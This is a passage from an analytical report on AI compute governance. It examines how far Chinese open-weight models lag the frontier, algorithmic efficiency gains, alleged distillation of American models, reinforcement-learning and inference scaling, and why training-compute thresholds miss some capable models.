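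Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a partial example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model could build complete attacks on software by itself. The Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities about five months later. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but its estimate of the delay is close to those of AISI and Epoch AI.

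Other biases make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not adjust its set-up to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Chinese developers also keep some models private. Alibaba, for example, sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. Premise 5 concerns what a country can produce, and the lag of published weights is only an upper limit on how far behind its developers are.

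A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, from the beginning of September 2026, scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic had gained about as much in ten weeks as OpenAI had in eight months. A three-month lag at the end of 2026 may therefore mean a larger difference in ability than a six-month lag did a year earlier.

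Allowing for all this, the best open weights are probably three to seven months behind the best models on sale, and somewhat further behind the best that exist. Ergo's position suggests that chips may not explain the whole lag. Amazon alone owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies combined, yet its best open model is about three months behind Moonshot's.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

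Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, such as designing better networks, choosing cleaner training text, or dividing compute more sensibly between model size and training data. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and estimating how the training compute needed to reach it changes from year to year.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, which used more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). But the data end before developers began training models to reason at length, and accuracy in predicting text is only a rough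 guide to what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, used scores on practical tests and found somewhat faster progress. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's data on individual models allow a rough check. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on the Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth as much compute and scores 133. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level of capability therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, and probably faster, because V3 is the better model.

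DeepSeek's models gained 13 points on the index in the year from V3 to V3.2, with only a quarter more training compute. V3 took 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0×10²⁴ and scores 142, and V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2×10²⁴ and scores 146. Some of the gain may have come from other companies' models, which the index doesn't distinguish from DeepSeek's own improvements.

Threefold a year is therefore a cautious estimate of the current rate, and the true rate could be considerably higher.

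### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, challenges the idea that methods improve at the same rate for everyone. Earlier work implied that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others drawn from other studies added less than another tenfold.

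They found most of the rest when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage is modest in small models but grows with compute. Including such effects, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain for the largest models, most of it from the transformer. Small models had improved far less.

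To see why this can happen, suppose a model's error falls with training compute C as C^(−a) under an old method and as C^(−b) under a new one, where b is larger than a. The old method then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new one, so the efficiency gain is proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20 percent larger than a, a developer with ten times as much compute gets a gain 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6 times as large. Its tenfold advantage in operations becomes a sixteenfold advantage in effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods).

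Better methods may work best for whoever has more chips, which would make it harder for a state to use them to make up for a shortage of chips. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many innovations other than the transformer depend little on scale, and both American and Chinese developers now use transformers at a far larger scale than in those experiments. The sixteenfold disadvantage is illustrative, and the real one could be close to tenfold.

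### Wider access and a further frontier

Better methods also help the leader, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When efficiency improves, a given capability requires less compute, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. Developers who already have a lot of compute can use the same methods to build more capable models, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors in compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and everyone else reaches them later.

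With today's methods, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could get the same result with about 9,700 H100s in 2027, 3,200 in 2028 and 1,100 in 2029. By early 2030 it would need fewer than the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent from one foreign data centre without an American licence. A developer with 290,000 H100s, enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would benefit from the same improvements and still have ten times as much effective compute as one with 29,000.

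Efficiency therefore undermines premise 5 for any fixed level of capability, but it doesn't by itself let others catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. Pilz, Heim and Brown see the delay as useful because the leaders can discover a dangerous capability and prepare for it before many others have it. How useful the delay is depends on how long it lasts.

### The lag that compute alone predicts

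Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. A follower uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate, but has only 1/k of the leader's compute. If the leader has E₀ × g^t at time t, in years, the follower has E₀ × g^t / k. The follower reaches the leader's level after a lag L, when

g^(t+L) / k = g^t,

which gives g^L = k, or

L = ln(k) / ln(g).

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in methods. The table gives the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming methods improve threefold a year. It covers both growth rates used earlier for the largest training runs.

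| Growth in training compute | g | Lag for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 | 14 months |
| Fivefold a year | 15 | 10 months |

Both are longer than the observed lag of three to seven months. The formula gives seven months only if g is about 50, which would require methods to improve tenfold a year. It gives four months only if g is 1,000.

Comparing single training runs makes the difference even larger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 11 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Grok 4 used 86 times as much, though it calls its estimates for the American models speculative. With g at 15, K2.5 should have been 11 months behind GPT-5 and 20 months behind Grok 4. It came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index in less than six months, and passed Grok 4 in less than seven.

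The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in effective compute from a developer's lag. A developer that is four months behind when g is 15 performs as if the leader had only 15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5 times as much effective compute. If the leader actually has ten times as much compute, something is making the developer's compute about four times as effective. If the lag is 6.5 months, the multiplier is a little over two.

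Part of the multiplier may come from knowing what works. Leading developers spend much of their compute on experiments, many of which presumably fail. A follower can read the published results, hire people who know the unpublished ones, or infer from a competitor's product that an approach is worth trying. It can then spend more of its compute on the final model. The tests may also overstate how capable open models are, and some Chinese developers have had more compute than the national totals indicate because they rented chips abroad. The most disputed explanations are distillation and better engineering.

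### How distillation works

At each position in a text, a model in pre-training assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training increases the probability of the token that actually came next. In distillation, the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, take the place of that text. If the weaker model, or student, can see the teacher's probabilities as well, it learns which other tokens would also have been reasonable. Training then minimises

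−Σ p(v) × log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text of its answers, so each answer carries less information, but the student can still imitate it.

Good answers from a teacher model save compute because the model trained on them doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Suppose a model can solve a kind of mathematical problem once in 100 attempts. To learn from its own successes, it has to generate about 100 solutions for each correct one. A teacher that succeeds half the time produces a correct solution about every two attempts, with the intermediate steps if its output includes them.

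DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, and the second solved 73 percent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation took less computing power and worked better for a small model, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

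### How much of it there has been

Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model against the terms of service. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this since 2024. The agencies alleged that the companies had bought subscriptions in bulk to train on the outputs, and that this had let DeepSeek understate its model's cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

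Most of the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic and appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, a Washington think tank that works on technology and national security. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Some customers used "transfer stations", services that pass requests on to an American model and hide where they came from. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release.

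Anthropic has since raised its figure for Moonshot to more than 23 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI has separately accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The companies produced these counts themselves, and both compete with the developers they accuse. SCSP also notes that using a transfer station doesn't prove that a customer is distilling anything.

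Even the largest counts of exchanges provide little data compared with pre-training. If an average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would provide 115 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale therefore can't replace pre-training, for which a developer still needs thousands of chips. But a better model can supply worked solutions for post-training, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference.

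The counts also correlate poorly with model quality. DeepSeek has by far the smallest total but still produces some of the best open weights. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because DeepSeek may have drawn on other companies' models, or Anthropic may have missed most of DeepSeek's accounts.

### The case for better engineering

The rival explanation is that limited computing power forced Chinese developers to use it more efficiently. Osmonbekov quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who credits forms of attention that require less computation. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones to decide which are relevant. In a text of 100,000 tokens, that takes about 5 billion comparisons. If the model first selects the 2,000 most promising earlier tokens for each new one, it needs about 200 million, plus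 the computation used to select them. Burke estimates that complexity falls about tenfold.

AISI's prices support this explanation. DeepSeek V4-Pro is about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at DeepSeek's advertised prices, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Prices include profit margins, and a company may sell below cost to win customers, but a 45-fold difference is hard to explain by margins alone. Training on another model's answers also doesn't make a model's architecture cheaper to run.

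More efficient attention saves the most computing power on long texts, so it helps inference and training with long chains of reasoning more than ordinary pre-training. It probably can't account for the whole multiplier of two to four.

SCSP uses Epoch AI's index to show the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points behind in November 2025. Either distillation or better engineering could have produced this pattern, and SCSP accepts that it cannot tell which from test scores. Both probably contributed, since a developer needs good engineering to train a strong model on another model's answers, and those answers are useful however good its engineering is.

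### What a distilling follower needs from the leader

The effect of a restriction depends on which explanation is right. If the lag is short because of engineering, it will stay short whatever American companies do with their models, but if it is short because of distillation, China needs to be able to query the leading models to keep it that way.

Keeping weights private does not prevent distillation, because a student model can be trained using only the teacher model's answers. A law that bans American developers from publishing weights but lets them sell access worldwide would therefore not prevent it either. Developers would have to check who their customers are, hide the reasoning behind answers and detect suspicious patterns of use, or keep their best models off the market, which is the most reliable option but also the most expensive.

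Blocking distillation also requires every American company to succeed, because a Chinese developer that loses access to one company's model can turn to another's. Constantin, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot began to distil Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Even if every company succeeded, a Chinese developer could still download Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, and read all its output probabilities without opening an account.

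A model trained only by imitation will also have difficulty overtaking its teacher. Its developer must wait until the teacher is available, collect its answers, train on them and release the result. Distillation can therefore explain a lag of three or four months, but it is a poor explanation for no lag at all. A developer that wanted to take the lead would need enough compute to find new solutions itself.

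### The delays of late 2026

In November 2026, Chinese developers faced pressure on both routes because American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation and the new American rule on rented compute abroad had taken effect. Reuters reported the first effects on 26 November, in a story The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

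Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but didn't. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule on foreign compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it would replace. A project of that size could easily have been late anyway.

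Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial for developing Kimi K3. Moonshot expects that losing access to them completely would lengthen the interval between major releases from six months to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. Constantin adds that Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Zhipu has already switched on part of a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips.

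A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as the last. If Moonshot's models are two months behind on release and it publishes one every six months, its lag rises from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. With a release every twelve months, the lag rises to fourteen months and averages eight. Releases from other Chinese developers would narrow the gap somewhat, unless the same shortage slowed them too. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests a gap of up to nine months, which fits this calculation.

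The evidence is thin so far. Reuters' sources were anonymous, the rule had been in force for only a week, and a developer under pressure from investors has reason to blame a missed deadline on Washington. But MiniMax's founder has also complained of a lack of compute. Zhipu responded on 23 November by releasing GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said that a new design made GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, a developer with too few chips for a larger model got much of the benefit from a smaller one.

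These reports give premise 5 limited support. Compute and access to American models both seem to matter, since losing them causes delays. But the delays last months, and none of the people Reuters spoke to expected either company to stop producing near-frontier models.

### If the leader slowed down

In every lag described so far, the follower is chasing a leader that keeps advancing. A LessWrong post of 1 December 2026 argues that today's lag matters less than the lag there would be if the leader slowed down. The two can be very different, and a government needs the second figure to know how long it could delay its own developers before others caught up.

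Let K be the leader's current advantage in effective compute, g₁ the leader's yearly growth after it slows down and g₂ the follower's. The follower draws level after

T = ln(K) / ln(g₂ / g₁) years.

If the four-month lag reflects what the follower could do alone, K is about 2.5, as calculated above. If the lag is short because the follower uses the leader's answers and ideas, the follower's disadvantage on its own may be closer to the full tenfold gap in compute. The table assumes that the follower's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year in both cases.

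| What the leader does | K = 2.5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely (g₁ = 1) | 5 months | 14 months |
| Buys no more chips but keeps improving its methods (g₁ = 3) | 12 months | 30 months |

The second column applies only to capabilities that the leader keeps to itself. If the leader stops but continues to sell its best model, the follower can keep learning from that model and may catch up in about five months. It would then have to advance without a better model to learn from, and with a tenth of the compute. If the leader also stops selling its best models, the follower has to reproduce their capabilities independently. Its own methods might then improve more slowly than threefold a year because it would have fewer new ideas to copy, and the lag would be longer than the table shows.

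## Whether pre-training is still the bottleneck

Premise 6 is that the scarcity stays where the controls apply. Officials wrote most of the compute thresholds described so far with a single huge pre-training run in mind. Developers now also use their chips for a lot of other work, some of which needs neither the best chips nor a large cluster.

### What developers spend their compute on

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training runs behind released models, including post-training, made up less than half of what the developers spent on compute for research and development. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and models that the companies never released.

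| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Final runs therefore took about 7 percent of its compute spending, and pre-training was only part of that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Experiments account for a somewhat smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

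OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to reverse the drop once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up post-training, and GPT-6 Astra did. But at the rent of $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, Astra's training run would have cost about $1.4 billion, less than 3 percent of the $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

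### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check has grown especially fast. These tasks include solving mathematics problems with known solutions and writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely.

In a common version, each attempt counts in proportion to its score minus the average score for that task. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times, with successes scored 1 and failures 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, they all count zero and the model learns nothing from them.

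The method therefore takes much less computing power when the model is already good. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem fails all 16 attempts about 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶), and the work is wasted. A model with a 25 percent chance fails all 16 only 1 percent of the time.

Most of the chips' time goes on producing the attempts. By the rule given earlier, writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so learning needs more arithmetic. But a chip that is writing text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. If it reaches 5 percent of its peak speed when writing and 30 percent when learning, the times are in the ratio

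2 ÷ 0.05 : 6 ÷ 0.30 = 40 : 20,

and writing takes two-thirds of the total. If the developer discards half the attempts before the learning step, writing takes four-fifths. Reinforcement learning is therefore mostly inference, even though it is part of training.

### How far it scales

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

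R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. The best method had a measured B of about 2. With that value, using twice C_mid gives 80 percent of the possible gain, four times gives 94 percent, and eight times gives 98 percent, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

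Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely. They also found that methods have different ceilings, and that a method that looks better with little compute can end up worse with a lot. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling.

A larger starting model also raised the ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, ranks model size as the most important of the factors that Khatri and colleagues varied. The result suggests that reinforcement learning adds to a strong pre-trained model but can't replace one, though the comparison involves only two models, both tiny by frontier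 standards.

Developers have quickly scaled up reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model built on V3, took 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek reported at the end of 2025 that post-training V3.2 had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

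xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts the post-training at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be only a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model. Both could be right if xAI's chips spent equal time on the two stages but did a quarter as much arithmetic per hour in the second.

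Ord also thinks that Grok 4 gained little from all this, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models. A possible reason is that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to receive it, whereas in pre-training every token provides a correction.

The rapid increases in reinforcement learning also added far less to total compute than similar increases would now. When reinforcement learning takes 4 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about a third. When the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer that wants further gains of this kind then needs many more chips. Using the same chips more efficiently may help, and researchers are still working out how. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), for example, examines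 how best to scale the compute used to generate attempts.

### Starting from a published model

If pre-training is the expensive part, a developer can skip it by starting from a good pre-trained model that somebody else has published. R1-Zero is the best evidence for this strategy. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, reinforcement learning raised the model's score in a difficult mathematics competition from about 16 percent to over 70, close to the score of an early version of OpenAI's o1. The training would have taken about two days on V3's 2,048 chips and cost about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Because DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, many other developers could have afforded the same run.

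Other cases are less impressive. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model came to rival larger ones on some tests, though not the best models of the time. The smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone fell far short of R1. Zhipu also built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, but it was Zhipu's own.

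None of these models took the overall lead. They did well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but they kept the gaps of the models they started from. Cheap post-training can therefore bring a developer who starts from a published model close to the frontier in some fields. It has not been enough to overtake developers who post-train a larger model with more chips.

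Even so, every strong release reduces the compute that the next developer needs. If pre-training Kimi K3 took 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, as Cunningham estimated, post-training it on DeepSeek's scale would take another 2.4×10²⁴. At 10 percent utilisation, 5,000 H100s could do that in eight weeks. France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom each have a cluster of about that size or larger. Besides chips, they would need suitable tasks, reliable graders and experienced engineers.

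### Letting a model think for longer

A model can also do better without any change to its weights if it generates more text before it answers. It may write one long chain of reasoning, or make many separate attempts and choose among them. If each attempt has a chance p of success and something can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. A developer with no reliable way to check the answers can take the most common one, which raised R1-Zero's competition score to 87 percent. But this fails when the most common answer is wrong, and more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

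How much training can extra thinking replace? Ord cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that ten times as much inference improves results about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. This can be written as

E = T × I^a,

where T is the training compute, I the factor by which inference increases, and E the training compute that would give the same performance without it. The exponent a is between 0.48 (ten times the inference is worth three times the training) and 1.

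Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and wants it to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, roughly Astra's total. The model has 50 billion active parameters and normally answers in 1,000 tokens, which takes 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 running at 5 percent of its peak speed takes 2 seconds to produce such an answer. The last column uses the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent from one foreign data centre without a licence.

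| Ten times the inference is worth | Extra inference needed | H100 time per answer | Answers a day from 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the training | 100 times | 3 minutes | 330,000 |
| 5.6 times the training | 460 times | 15 minutes | 71,000 |
| 3 times the training | 16,000 times | 9 hours | 2,100 |

The same 760 chips would need about a century to train a model of Astra's size, so for anyone who wants a few thousand very good answers, letting a model think for longer takes far less computing power than training a larger one. But for a company with a billion users who each ask ten questions a day, the extra inference would use up the 10²⁷ operations saved in training within ten days, even in the best case.

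The last row is probably too optimistic. Ord notes that the benefit of increasing inference compute often levels off after a few orders of magnitude, although developers keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model.

### Weights that are easier to make and harder to use

Ord distinguishes between two uses of extra inference, and the difference matters for weight restrictions. Developers can use it when they serve users, which leaves the weights unchanged, or during training, which changes them.

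If most computing power goes to serving users, publishing or stealing a model's weights matters somewhat less, because whoever gets them still has to pay for the computing power to run them. A developer that uses 100 times as much inference for each copy of a new model can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so the model's first effects would be smaller. Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon. Extra inference would make more models good enough for them, including weaker ones that are already public.

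When developers use inference in training, the resulting ability is stored in the weights. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. Its network produced candidate moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the result of the search, then ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated this over 29 million games. By the end, the network played at a professional level without any search. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but notes that no laboratory had made this work well by October 2025.

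These two uses of inference have opposite effects on a weight restriction. A smaller pre-training run may now be enough to make a dangerous model, so more countries could produce one. But fewer of the people who download it could use its full ability on a large scale.

The protection on the users' side is probably temporary. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a task whose inference costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in a little over two years. Much of the fall comes from newer models rather than cheaper ways to run old ones, but users who can download the newer models still benefit.

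Ord's argument also assumed that pre-training had slowed and might have reached its limit. In the original paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord expected rapid growth in inference to lower the importance of open weights. In the October version, this became "somewhat lower". Since then, Astra's run, the largest yet, has shown that OpenAI still considers greater scale worth paying for. Ord had allowed for this, since models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer thinking and are still likely to be the most capable.

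### Weaker chips in more places

Reinforcement learning changes which chips are useful and where they can be located. Khatri and colleagues divided their chips into generators, which wrote the attempts, and trainers, which updated the weights. The two groups didn't have to stay synchronized, and the method worked best when the trainers could get up to eight updates ahead of the generators.

This division suits slow connections. In each step of the main experiments, the generators wrote 768 attempts with a limit of about 16,000 tokens each. Even with a few extra numbers for every token, they would send the trainers only about 100 megabytes. The trainers have to send back new weights, which total a terabyte for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. If each step took ten minutes and the generators received new weights every eight steps, a site would need a connection of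 about 1.7 gigabits per second.

Each generating site must still hold the whole model in memory, but 16 H100s are enough for that, compared with the 200 per site that DiLoCo needs. Prime Intellect tried the approach in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from attempts made on volunteers' machines around the world. The result was only slightly better than the model it started from, so the experiment showed that the method works but not that it can produce a frontier model.

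The speed at which a chip generates text depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, but export rules have mostly been based on arithmetic speed. China imported about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Their combined rated arithmetic speed equals that of 220,000 H100s, but each can fetch data from memory slightly faster than an H100, so for generating attempts they may be equivalent to more than a million H100s. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that the American government's new licence requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth. China also benefits because Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but less than a sixth of its rated speed on 4-bit numbers.

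A developer still needs a central cluster. If generators take two-thirds to four-fifths of the chips' time, the trainers take the rest, and they need fast links among themselves. Somebody also has to pre-train the model first. But the developer can use chips that would have been nearly useless in a pre-training run, including old ones, slow ones and small groups rented in several countries. The operator of a data centre that hosts the generators would see new weights arriving and text leaving, much as it would with an ordinary customer that serves a model to users.

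### What a threshold on training compute misses

A threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable. GPT-5 is one counterexample, since it was better than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Using more compute at inference weakens the relation further. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

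Inference during training counts towards the European compute total, but a developer that post-trains somebody else's model may still avoid a provider's duties. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as V3's pre-training, and V3.2's post-training used a little over 10 percent.

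Ord suggests a lower threshold for models post-trained to think for a long time, for instance 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. That would catch more of the right models but also many harmless ones, and regulators would lose the clear line that made compute attractive to them. The other option is to test what models can do. Testers then have to decide how much inference to allow, because a model that fails at a dangerous task in an hour may succeed in a week. Tests are also less useful to a country that wants to restrict weights, because they can take place only after a model is trained, whereas a regulator can see a large cluster beforehand.

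### Compute for experiments and AI researchers

The way OpenAI divides its compute spending suggests that the shift away from pre-training may not help countries with few chips, although the evidence so far seems to show that it does. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute is spent on work other than final runs, then a rival that has enough compute for only one such run has a tenth of what OpenAI thought it needed. Khatri and colleagues' study shows the same pattern on a small scale. Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and most of the other 300,000 went to working out how to do it.

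Denain and Wu reason that if followers can skip many of those experiments by learning from the leaders, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with 22.6 percent against OpenAI's 9.6 percent, but about two-fifths of its training cost went to a video generator. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to around 12 percent, which is a lower bound. Zhipu, at 12.3 percent, doesn't fit well either. Three companies are too few to settle whether the prediction holds.

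AI systems that do research could make experiments much more important. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how quickly the company's researchers have adopted coding agents, which write programs, run experiments and fix faults. By mid-August 2026, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though the company also had more chips than before.

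Much of the increase came within a few weeks. Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing spending of about $150 a day in early July and $600 a day by late August, and guessed that researchers had gained access to Astra. If so, a better model increased its developer's demand for compute. Epoch AI found that spending was doubling roughly every month.

The agents' own inference was probably still a small part of the total. A thousand researchers who averaged $2,000 a day for 250 days would use $500 million a year, or 1 percent of OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026. If that doubled every month for six more months, it would reach $32 billion a year. Spending can't keep doubling every month for long, but six months would be enough to make agents one of the company's main uses of chips.

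Each agent also proposes experiments that need additional chips. As agents reduce the work of programming, the number of experiments a developer has enough chips to run may set the pace of its research. OpenAI lists compute as one of the limits on its progress and expects it may matter more as other limits ease. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

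OpenAI also showed how easily chips can move between uses. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on Astra, and within a week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved most of these chips to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. Restricting one kind of training may therefore shift a developer's chips to other work rather than leave them idle.

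### Large clusters and large stocks

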